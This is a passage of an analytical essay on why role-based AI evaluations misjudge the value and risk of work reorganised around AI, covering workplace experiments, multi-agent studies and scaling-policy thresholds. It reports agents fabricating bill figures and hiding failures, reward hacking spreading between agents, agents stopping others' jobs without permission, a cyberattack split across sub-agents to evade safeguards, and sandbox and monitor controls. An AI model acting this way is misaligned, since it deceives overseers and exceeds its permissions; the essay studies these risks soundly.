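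Σ *w*<sub>r</sub>*z*<sub>r</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>r</sub>.

An agent earns credit for a group of four criteria only if it meets all of them. If it meets each one 90% of the time and its failures are unrelated, it earns credit for the group only 66% of the time. Requiring every criterion makes it harder to score well by reaching the right figure through faulty reasoning. In May 2026, the best result on the harder set was 45.9%, by Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

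JobBench takes workers' wishes into account, but it tests agents working alone. A high score would not show that people work well with the agent or would benefit from it. Workers might not benefit, for example, if their employer pays them mainly to do the tasks they would most like to give away.

Team tests don't necessarily favour workers either. One person with AI matched a pair at Procter & Gamble, and a company could take that as a reason to employ fewer people. The effect on developers would depend on which part of *f*(*K*, *L*) the benchmark rewarded. If developers compete to reach the same result with fewer minutes of human time, the best possible system needs no human time. A developer rewarded for the improvement that a person adds to the AI's work could raise its score by making the AI worse on its own. Kulveit and colleagues would also score users' learning and sense of control,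 which are harder to improve by removing the user. Their case that this would change what companies build rests mainly on economic theory and the general influence of benchmarks on research, and employers could still save on wages by choosing AI that works alone.

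## Does reorganising work change what AI achieves?

The history of factories and the models of task chains both suggest that the same AI system will be worth more to an organisation that reorganises its work. The direct test would be to randomly assign firms to use the same model in either an existing role or a redesigned process. Researchers do not appear to have done this yet. In one large experiment, people received AI while their work stayed the same. In another, every firm received AI, but only some learned how other firms had reorganised.

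### An AI assistant for individuals

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 employees of 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's programs for email, meetings and documents. The firms did not have to change anyone's job, and employees could choose whether to use the assistant.

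The current version of the paper reports that users saved two hours a week on email. A draft from May 2025 shows how much the saving depends on who counts as a user. Before the experiment, people spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Everyone who received a licence saved 1.3 hours on average, while people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved an estimated 3.6 hours. To get the larger figure, the researchers in effect divided the average saving by the increase in regular use that the licences caused, which works out at about 36 percentage points:

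1.3 / 0.36 ≈ 3.6.

This calculation assumes that occasional users saved nothing. If they saved a little, 3.6 hours is too high.

Little else changed. People answered about as many email threads as before, spent about as long in meetings and finished about as many documents. They used Copilot most in meetings, but one person cannot shorten a meeting unless the others agree. People with a licence did join meetings late or leave early slightly more often, which they could do without the others' agreement.

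Dillon and colleagues suggest that employees changed the habits they controlled but not those they shared with coworkers. This fits the case for redesign, but the experiment could not test it properly. The median participant had only one close coworker with an AI licence, so few teams could have reorganised. The researchers found no clear difference between people with more licensed coworkers and people with fewer, but even in the group with more, only 37% of close coworkers had access. The AI of 2023 may also not have been good enough to replace part of a meeting.

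A person's employer predicted their Copilot use much better than their industry or earlier work habits did. Employees with a licence used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75% at the firm with the highest. Dillon and colleagues could not tell why firms differed, though they mention training and management as possible reasons.

Microsoft sells Copilot and employs three of the paper's four authors, so the finding that so little changed is more believable than a very positive result would have been. But the data cover time and activity, not the value of the work, so they would not show it if people spent those two hours (5% of a 40-hour week) on something more important.

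### Teaching startups how others reorganised

In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) gave 515 young companies the same AI and varied what the founders knew about using it. The experiment took place within a three-month online programme. Just over half of the companies already had customers and about a third had revenue, according to Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. Each company received around $25,000 worth of computing credits and software, and three hours of technical training a week.

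The only planned difference was in a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 companies in the control group studied standard startup methods, such as describing their ideal customer and testing ideas cheaply. The other 255 studied companies that had organised their production around AI. Nielsen, in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, describes four of these case studies:

| Company | Conventional process | Process in the case study |
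|---|---|---|
| Gamma (presentation software) | A product manager writes a specification, then a designer, an engineer and a tester each do their part | AI generates versions of a feature, and one product manager releases them after testing the AI's work |
| Ryz Labs (prototypes) | A team builds one version over several months | A founder gives the same specification to several AI coding tools and tries the results on users |
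| FazeShift (collecting customers' payments) | Eight steps, with clerks moving information between programs | AI does the whole sequence, and people deal with exceptions |
| Ranger (software testing) | Staff deliver the service by hand | The founder sells the manual service first, then automates the routine parts and raises money last |

These cases involve more than giving a person's task to AI. FazeShift's process is a long chain in the sense that Demirer and colleagues use. Gamma's process has fewer hand-offs but adds the task of designing tests that show whether the AI's changes improve the product.

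The companies that saw the case studies reported 8.8 uses of AI on average, 44% more than the control group's 6.1. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside capital, while their demand for labour did not change.

The two groups used AI about equally for research, writing and sales drafts. The extra uses were mostly in product development, strategy and running the business, so a test of how well AI writes or does research would not have shown the difference between the groups. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a company that replaced its chain of dispatcher, scheduler, bookkeeper and collections staff with a sequence of AI modules. A role-based evaluation would have tested those four jobs separately.

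The revenue figure does not mean that a typical founder should expect revenue to double, because the gains were largest among the top tenth of companies. Suppose that 95 of every 100 companies earn $1,000 in either group, while the top five earn $20,000 each without the case studies and $55,000 each with them. Average revenue would be 1.9 times as high with the case studies ($3,700 rather than $1,950), although 95% of the companies gained nothing. The real results were less lopsided than this.

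It is also unclear how much of the gain came from reorganising work around AI. Buteau reports an estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. The treated companies had 2.7 more uses, and 1.26 to the power of 2.7 is about 1.9, so the estimate restates the original revenue effect per use. It assumes that the case studies raised revenue only by getting companies to use AI in more ways. But Ranger's founder sold a manual service before automating anything, and founders who copied this step could have earned more within ten weeks without help from AI.

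The same case study may explain some of the fall of about $220,000 in demand for capital, which was measured by how much founders said they wanted to raise. Founders who had just studied a company that put off raising money might ask for less even if their costs were the same.

The count of AI uses also has problems. Founders reported their own uses every week, and those who had spent an hour hearing about new ones may have been better at noticing what to report, although Kim, Kim and Koning did have two people independently review each entry and remove duplicates. *The Mapping Problem*, a post on the blog thinkingaides that its author drafted with AI, objects to one of the largest categories, "Product and Strategy Design". The category combines companies that put AI into their products with companies that used it to plan their strategy, so an increase there may not mean that anyone's work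 was organised differently.

thinkingaides also points out that the researchers counted finished tasks without measuring how good the work was. One company replaced a part-time designer with AI, and another used an AI agent to plan clinical trials. A mistake in a trial plan could take far longer than ten weeks to come to light. In the accounting example earlier, the fastest arrangement let through the most errors, and a count of finished reports would have made it look the best.

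Even with these problems, this is the strongest experimental evidence that firms with the same AI can get very different results from it. Founders with technical backgrounds did not gain more than others, which suggests that the control group lacked ideas about where to use AI more than the skill to use it. However, the researchers randomly assigned only advice, and each company then decided what to do with it. The companies also had a median of four people, and a team that small has few established procedures to give up. The older factories studied by McElheran and colleagues lost productivity when they adopted AI, partly because they abandoned good management practices.

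### Companies built around AI from the start

If redesign is hard for established companies, it makes sense to look at companies that never had an older process. Kim and Koning's *AI-Native Firms* (2026) compares startups built around AI with others from the same industry and years. The data cover companies that went through the startup programme Y Combinator between 2020 and 2024, and other US companies that first raised venture capital in that period.

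The AI-native companies had 25% fewer employees. Engineers made up a 13% larger share of their staff, while the shares of entry-level workers and managers were each about 15% smaller. Investors valued the two kinds of company about equally. If the valuations were exactly equal, the AI-native companies would be worth a third more per employee.

That does not mean each employee produced a third more. A startup's valuation mostly reflects what investors expect it to earn later, and investors may have paid extra for any company connected to AI. The founders who chose to build around AI could also have been more able, or picked products that need fewer staff.

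Kim and Koning distinguish two ways AI could make a company smaller. It can change how the staff work, or it can be part of what the company sells. They find that putting AI into the product is a main way for startups to do more knowledge work without large teams. For example, a company that sells automated bookkeeping can serve thousands of customers without hiring a bookkeeper for each group, even if its own sales and software teams work in the usual way. This is closer to Bresnahan's point about online shopping than to Ford's new invoice process, because the important change is that customers switch to a different kind of service.

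Companies that rely most on AI have a smaller share of entry-level jobs, which complicates evaluation because tests built from today's occupations contain many tasks that junior staff do. Comparing these companies with others cannot show whether AI does those tasks, whether senior staff do them with AI's help, or whether the companies never needed them done.

### What Anthropic's customers say

Interviews can show what companies changed, which staffing data cannot. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Anthropic's Claude models. Interviewees said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. They described few layoffs but less hiring.

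This supports the case for redesign, with some reservations. Anthropic sells Claude, and a company that stopped using it because it was useless would not have been in the sample. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose companies for their range, from new startups to century-old manufacturers, and did not try to make the sample representative. Cause and effect could also run the other way. Managers have more reason to reorganise for a use that already looks valuable, so valuable uses and reorganisation would go together even if reorganising added nothing.

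Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article about the interviews, reports that two-thirds of the companies had reduced hiring because of AI, and nine had cut back on contractors for work such as software development, customer service and legal tasks. Only two had eliminated jobs completely through automation and laid people off. Among the uses with a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output, 19% reduced its costs and 7% directly benefited employees.

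A test of one person's work would miss some of the obstacles. At one company, heavy users of AI handed the IT team seven pages of generated instructions or had Claude write to the entire staff, until a colleague announced that he would not read their AI emails. Suppose an email takes a few seconds to generate, saving the sender perhaps a quarter of an hour, but each of ten recipients needs ten minutes to work out what it means. A test of the sender's task would record the time saved but not the hour and 40 minutes the recipients lost.

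In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem at the company, where human attention limits how much agent output staff can use.

Errors also passed from one person's work into another's. A chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast used outdated assumptions. The mistake would have been harder to find if the forecast had gone straight into the next step of a longer process. Removing intermediate checks creates this risk, so companies that reorganise need to decide who will look for such mistakes.

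AI also let people do work outside their jobs, which then created new work for their companies. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, built software to monitor filtration, and a former airport operations manager built a program for tracking vehicles. Neither task would appear in a test based on the person's old role, so the test would miss both the benefit and the later problem of who repairs the software when it breaks. The operations director of a large law firm considered building a recruitment dashboard in the same way but dropped the idea after working out what it would cost.

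Employees sometimes had good reasons to keep their improvements to themselves. One executive found that staff would not say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. At other companies, supervisors used AI-generated reports on workloads and error rates to question people about drops in efficiency. Workers who expect this have even less reason to reveal a faster method. A company can only redesign work around these methods if it knows about them, so how it shares the gains could affect how much redesign takes place.

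AI can now draft certain legal documents that junior lawyers used to write for practice. Some law firms have junior and senior lawyers review the AI's draft together so that the juniors still develop judgement. This may well take longer than having a senior lawyer check the draft alone. Someone who measured only the hours spent on each document would count the joint review as waste, even though in ten years the firm will need people who can catch the AI's mistakes.

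### Agents and people on the same tasks

All of these studies are about people who use AI. An agent that does the whole task may already work differently from a person, even when the task comes from an existing job. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded the screens and keystrokes of 48 freelancers as they did 16 tasks, such as analysing data, designing a logo and building a web page. They gave the same tasks to ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands. They then used software to divide the recordings into steps that they could compare.

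At a high level, the agents and people shared 83% of their steps and nearly always did them in the same order. But where people used programs with windows and menus, such as Excel or PowerPoint, the agents wrote code in 93.8% of cases, even for design.

The agents were better with formats such as HTML, and often failed when a task ended with converting the result into a Word document or a slide deck. That conversion might not be necessary if another program handled the next step. In that case, an evaluator who insists on a slide deck is partly testing whether the agent can meet a requirement that exists because the next worker is a person. A slide deck is still the right thing to ask for if the client is a person who has to give a talk.

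The agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed successfully. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, while the two OpenHands versions cost $0.94 and $2.39. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, and some agents hid their failures. One agent that could not read photographs of bills made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet. Another could not extract figures from the company reports it had received, so it searched for other reports online.

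The low price is misleading because some of the figures are invented, and to catch them someone has to open the bill and read it, which is most of the original job. Much more capable models have come out since 2025, so these failure rates are out of date.

Some of the freelancers used AI themselves. Those who used it for individual steps kept much the same workflow and worked 24.3% faster than people without it. Those who handed the whole task to AI were 17.7% slower because they had to spend so much time reviewing and debugging. This is weak evidence against redesign, because only about a quarter of the 48 recordings involved AI and three-quarters of those used it for single steps, which leaves roughly three people in the slower group. The freelancers also chose how to use AI, and Wang and colleagues think that less skilled workers were more likely to hand over everything.

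One small demonstration in the study comes close to the missing comparison between an old role and a new process. The AI agent Manus had failed a data analysis task because it could not navigate the folders to find the right files. The researchers then divided the work differently, having a person collect the files and the same agent do the rest. Manus produced a correct spreadsheet, and the work took 68.7% less time than a person needed alone.

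A role-based test would have given Manus no credit for the analysis, because it failed at an earlier step. But the researchers picked a task they knew the agent had failed, and they knew which step had stopped it. A second attempt might have gone better even without help. To show how often such a change works, they would have to choose tasks in advance and run the agent many times with and without the change.

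They also found that copying the human workflow more closely sometimes helped, so redesign was not always the solution. For the bills, they described to the agent how a person had done the work, opening the images one by one before combining the figures, and it then completed the task correctly. The same kind of description made no difference for the task with the folders, because the agent already knew what to do but could not do it.

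### Large teams of agents

A company could also organise work in ways that don't resemble any employee's job. For example, a few staff could direct dozens of AI agents to formalise a mathematical proof thousands of pages long.

Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. This work suits large teams of agents unusually well, because a long proof divides into smaller results that different agents can work on at the same time, and the computer rejects any piece that does not follow from the others. Nobody has to check the logic line by line, so adding agents creates little extra checking for people. Staff still have to check that the formal definitions and the final statement mean what mathematicians intended, because the computer cannot detect that a valid proof is of the wrong theorem.

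No existing job would be a sensible basis for testing such a team. Testing whether one agent formalises a small result as well as a specialist does would be useful, but it would not show whether dozens of agents could keep their definitions consistent across thousands of pages, or how much direction they would need from the staff.

If the team finished the proof, the way it was organised would not necessarily be the reason, because a single agent could also use the proof checker's feedback. Testing this would require giving one agent the same proof checker, help from staff and total computing budget, and seeing how far it got. Most office work has no equivalent of the proof checker, so a similar team of agents preparing contracts or financial forecasts would produce far more work than its employer could safely accept without reading it.

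## Do tests of single roles misjudge risk?

A role-based test gives one model a single role, and an expert reads whatever it produces. If the model behaves well, its developer has some reason to call it safe. But after a firm reorganises, hundreds of copies of that model may pass work to one another, with access to more of the firm's systems and fewer people reading the results. A single-role test can miss dangers that appear only in that arrangement. It can also exaggerate danger, because a firm that redesigns a process can remove access that a human employee would have needed.

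### When people cannot read everything

Review capacity is the amount of AI output that the people responsible for it can check. Firms can run short of it even though role-based tests rarely do. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports findings from the October 2026 study of Anthropic's staff by Wilmers and colleagues. Agents overtook employees in total hours worked in March, and by August they worked six hours for every human hour. Even non-technical employees would need about half of their working week to read everything their agents produce.

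If reading all the agents' output would take a share *w* of the week, and an employee can spare a share *s*, the employee can read at most *s*/*w* of it. If reading everything would take half the week, someone with one day of a five-day week to spare could read 0.2/0.5, or 40%. If the agents doubled their output, that would fall to 20%. Checking takes longer than reading, so the employee could properly check an even smaller share.

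Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person. That figure may overstate the delay, since a session left open over lunch presumably counts as waiting, and staff at a company that makes agents probably use them more than most people do. But firms will be tempted to remove checks, because a manager can get more out of idle agents by dropping an approval step. In the accounting example, the arrangement with the fewest checks also let through the most errors.

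### When no agent is responsible for the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine at writing a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. All nine ran on the same model.

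The instructions required a program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Of the 100 patients in the test data, 28 had sepsis. The budget covered treatment for only 14 patients, so a program that stayed within it would miss at least half of the cases. Catching 27 cases, the fewest that would meet the 95% goal, would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to give up.

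With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and five points or less for two weaker models. But on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A tester could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the single agent's score, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

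Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data. When they saw it miss patients, they were more likely to leave the problem alone because it was outside their own part of the work. Single agents caught an average of 24 percentage points more of the cases, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

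That adjustment is less conclusive than it looks. The AI model that searched the transcripts for these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgement, although it had to support each behaviour it reported with a quotation. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Still, the coder's habit of keeping to the assigned module left nobody in this team looking after the patients, even though it would do well in a test of a coder's job.

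The nine agents all had the same instructions, but in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent worked for a different person, and those people had to share something scarce. The study used 77 scenarios and up to five models, and usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. The table shows Claude Opus 5's scores as a percentage of the best possible result.

| What people share | What the agents have to do | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
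|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Run the most important research jobs overnight | 64% | 30% |
| A software release deadline | Fix and merge the most valuable changes in time | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Fit in urgent patients and rebook those they displace | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In a fourth setting, ordering food or booking a holiday for a group, a single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as a team did. Paliskara and colleagues chose requests that current models can handle individually, so each of these agents might have passed a test of its own job.

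Many agents did nothing when larger groups shared the computing budget. As the number of people rose from four to 16, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25%. Agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models also stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a test that measured only completed work would have rewarded it.

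Much of this is poor service, which is far from catastrophic, and agents that cannot share a budget would also work together badly in a cyberattack. The interference is more worrying, because an agent tested in a single role has no rivals for the budget whose jobs it could stop, so the test cannot reveal this behaviour.

### When agents copy each other

Cheating can also pass from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested agents on programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer. An honest agent submits correct code that fails this test, or reports the fault. A cheating agent breaks the instructions by writing code that recognises the test and returns the wrong answer. This is reward hacking, the same kind of behaviour that spoiled METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol.

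Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 16,000 of them on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Of those who saw in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

With these figures, a low rate of cheating in solo tests could become a high one in a team. Suppose each of 16 agents has a 7% chance of cheating, independently of the others. The chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%. If the system accepts the cheat and 94% of the others copy it, nearly the whole team will be cheating by the next round in about two runs out of three. The real chance is probably lower, because agents cheat more on some problems than others, which would concentrate the cheats in fewer runs.

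Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. They could still see code that passed the faulty test. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

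Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

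Most of the experiments began with a planted example of cheating. In the live teams, which had no planted example, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents that received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. So part of the apparent team problem came from the rule for accepting work, and a tester could have found it with a single agent by including that rule. In a research swarm at Google DeepMind, cheating also began without a planted example and then spread through a shared library of accepted proofs, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

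Agents built on the same model can also fail together without copying each other, because they tend to make the same decisions. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese digest of experiments by Anthropic, describes agents that get in each other's way because they all make the same choice, even though that choice is sensible for each agent alone.

Shared flaws matter most when one copy of a model checks another. Suppose a model misses 10% of errors, and three copies review the same work. If they missed errors independently, 0.1% of errors would get past all three. But if half of each copy's misses came from a blind spot they all share, about 5% would get through. Testing one copy alone would show a 10% miss rate in both cases.

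False statements can pass from one step of a process to the next in the same way. In the group bookings, Opus 5 agents made unsupported claims about a person in 58% of runs, according to an AI judge. Paliskara and colleagues did not show that these claims made the results worse, but an agent that receives such a claim often has no way to check it.

### More access, speed and reach

Firms tend to give agents wider permissions as the agents prove useful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine. Anthropic divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do, and reports that better training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood while the potential damage keeps growing. If expected harm is likelihood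 multiplied by damage, it doubles when a model fails a tenth as often but can do 20 times the damage. A role-based test can help estimate the likelihood, but the potential damage depends on what the firm has connected the model to.

Large teams of agents also work faster than people can supervise them. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. A supervisor who checked once a day would have had one chance to intervene before they finished.

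Teams of agents may also be able to do more harm than a single agent. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs and share what they found on a forum. Using Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws, according to 冷眸, while agents working separately found 21. The team used about four times as much computing, measured in output tokens, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the core folders that the separate agents had been told to search. Inside those folders, the two methods used a similar amount of computing per flaw. But they had only 12 flaws in common, so a test of agents working separately would have missed most of what the team could find.

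An attacker can also divide a harmful job so that no single agent sees enough of it to refuse. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that one hacking group did this in a real cyberattack, spreading the work across sub-agents to get past the model's safeguards. Each sub-agent might have passed a test of whether it refuses to help with hacking.

### How redesign can lower the risk

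These dangers come from how firms arrange the work, which they can change. A human job combines many kinds of access because one person does many things. An agent that took over a bookkeeping clerk's whole job, for example, would have access to invoices, payroll and bank deposits.

A redesigned workflow could separate a clerk's tasks. One agent can only read invoices, ordinary software compares its record with the order, and a second agent prepares the payment but cannot change the supplier's bank details. Suppose a fraudster's invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay into a new account. In a role-based test, an agent with a clerk's full access might follow the instruction and send the money, which the tester would rightly count as a serious failure. In the redesigned workflow, the same error by the first agent could only produce a false record, and the software would detect that it did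 not match the order. The test would correctly identify the model's weakness but overstate the firm's likely loss.

The Fermat experiment limited access further. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet connection. A single gateway connected the sandbox to the model, the shared code and a shared database. Software checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all of the team's actions. A mathematician hired for the same project would expect a web browser and email, but the agents could work without them because each sandbox already contained the mathematical library they needed.

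A large team can therefore do hard work under tight limits. In Anthropic's first formalisation of the theorem, in September, a researcher directed dozens of agents for 11 days. The 1,000 agents had no such direction and used a third as many output tokens. However, they started with 47 results from the earlier proof, so the times are not directly comparable. Finishing a proof does not show that the controls would hold against agents trying to escape, and Martin warns that no single layer of defence is enough. Mathematics also needs unusually little contact with the outside world, while an agent that negotiates with suppliers cannot work in isolation.

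Agents that act only through a gateway also leave a fuller record than employees, who settle many things in conversation. Software can read the whole record even when people cannot. For example, a firm could automatically stop a process when an agent requests a file it has no reason to open. Monitoring software that uses the same model as the agents may share their blind spots, so a different model or a simple fixed rule would often be better.

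Srinivasan and colleagues tried to separate coding from checking by requiring another coder, a dedicated reviewer or the manager to approve each part of the program. None of these kinds of review reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped two of the models somewhat. The best remedy combined a written safety specification, given to all the coders, with a safety lead who was responsible for the finished program and could change any part of it.

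Teams reorganised in both ways caught about 32 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than ordinary teams, while single agents caught 24 points more. The reorganised teams performed about as well as single agents with extra safety instructions. The single-agent result was therefore a poor estimate of how ordinary teams performed, but a reasonable, if slightly low, estimate for the reorganised teams. The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals, some for unethical projects such as evading sanctions. In that test, adding an independent ethics lead raised a Claude Opus 4.1 team's ethics score above a single agent's.

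Simple rules also worked well in some of the shared settings. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic's agents rules such as booking urgent patients the same day and acting on information from relatives, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, higher than that of one agent serving everyone without those rules. For group orders, they blocked checkout until the agent placing the order had read all its messages. An Opus 5 team then got 73% of the orders it had previously got wrong right, compared with 46% when they reran the team without the block.

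However, the same fix did not work everywhere. A team lead improved the use of the computing budget, but letting only a lead place the group order did no better than a rerun. The researchers also designed these fixes after seeing how the teams failed, and a firm may not learn how its own team fails until the failure has done some damage.

How well Vaid's remedies worked depended heavily on timing. After a chat message warned that the test was faulty, 20% of agents still cheated if the system had not yet accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if it had. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before accepting any work. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, since agents could no longer copy them, but nobody has tested this.

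How much such controls should count depends on who is using the test. A hospital that runs one fixed process can count the controls it has built, if staff do not switch them off when work piles up. A developer that sells a model to thousands of customers cannot assume that all of them will appoint a safety lead, and an attacker who steals the model will not build a sandbox. The dangerous arrangements that somebody could plausibly build therefore matter most to a developer's decision about release.

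### How closely simulated teams resemble real ones

The three studies leave out many of the protections that real firms have. A hospital would normally test a sepsis program on its own patients before relying on it, and would probably notice if the program missed half the cases. Software companies often have tests that programmers cannot see. The sepsis study also set two goals that could not both be met and treated the single agent's compromise as the correct one, although a team that kept to the budget was still following one of its instructions.

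Simulations can also understate risk. The clinic runs covered one morning, while a real clinic's agents would work for months, and a bad habit could stay in their shared notes throughout. Real groups may also have nobody who can appoint a lead. Paliskara and colleagues note that several people's agents can already add items to one DoorDash food order. Those people may have no agreed way to settle a dispute.

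How much these results apply to a redesigned workflow depends on how its agents work together. According to Anthropic, agents cooperate well when they can treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle to deal with long-lived equals that have their own goals. A fixed chain of agents that extract figures, convert them and write a summary is closer to the first case, and its main dangers are probably unchecked errors and shared blind spots. Agents are more likely to diffuse responsibility and copy each other's cheating when they divide up the work themselves and read each other's results.

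Real incidents justify the general concern. Besides the divided cyberattack, Anderson describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, and Anthropic agents that coordinated while pressuring an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. But incidents become known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often teams of agents behave badly.

The studies also can't be used to rank models by how safe they are in teams. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and most of Vaid's agents ran on one of OpenAI's. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

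More realistic tests would be expensive. Running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once with a team of Opus 5 agents requires processing about 3.4 billion tokens. Part of the problem is much cheaper to test for. In several experiments, Vaid gave one agent a file containing a teammate's accepted cheat instead of running a live team. Any tester could add such a file to an ordinary role-based test. But that test would not show whether nine agents would each leave the safety of the finished program to the others, because the tester would have to divide the work among them to find out.

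## Should danger thresholds for automated AI research refer to jobs or to the pace of progress?

One danger that AI companies' safety rules cover is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. If this went fast enough, new dangers could appear before anyone had prepared for them. A company can watch for it by testing whether a model could do a researcher's job, or by measuring whether AI is improving faster than it used to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each include both kinds of test in their rules.

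### From one junior researcher to the whole staff

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its safety policy in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). A model would reach the first level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the second if it dramatically sped up "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency.

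The entry-level test was supposed to give an early warning, but it became hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that it was getting harder to be confident and that the decision involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so this precaution did not depend on the threshold decision.

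Thresholds that refer to jobs are hard to apply partly because the jobs keep changing. A junior researcher who now spends the day directing agents does different work from a junior researcher in 2024, and it is unclear which of them a model has to replace to meet the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains the entry-level test. Under version 3.4, in force since July, models cross the threshold if either of these is true:

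- They could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of what is competitive.
- AI progress has doubled in pace, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Replacing the whole staff is much harder than replacing one junior member, so the job test now gives a later warning than it did in 2025. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements.

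### Why 9× becomes 81×

Anthropic uses "double the pace" to mean making two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, for a combined growth of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so a company moving at double the pace would achieve 81-fold growth in one year.

Researchers mostly affect the algorithms. If computing power still triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in that year to reach 81. That is three years of progress at the old rate (3 × 3 × 3), so algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

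The researchers themselves have to speed up even more, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally. The pace of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of the researchers' speed. If AI makes researchers *L* times as fast, the overall pace in Anthropic's example, relative to the old one, is

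*P* = (1 + √*L*) / 2.

| How much faster researchers work (*L*) | Overall pace (*P*) | Effective growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 9× |
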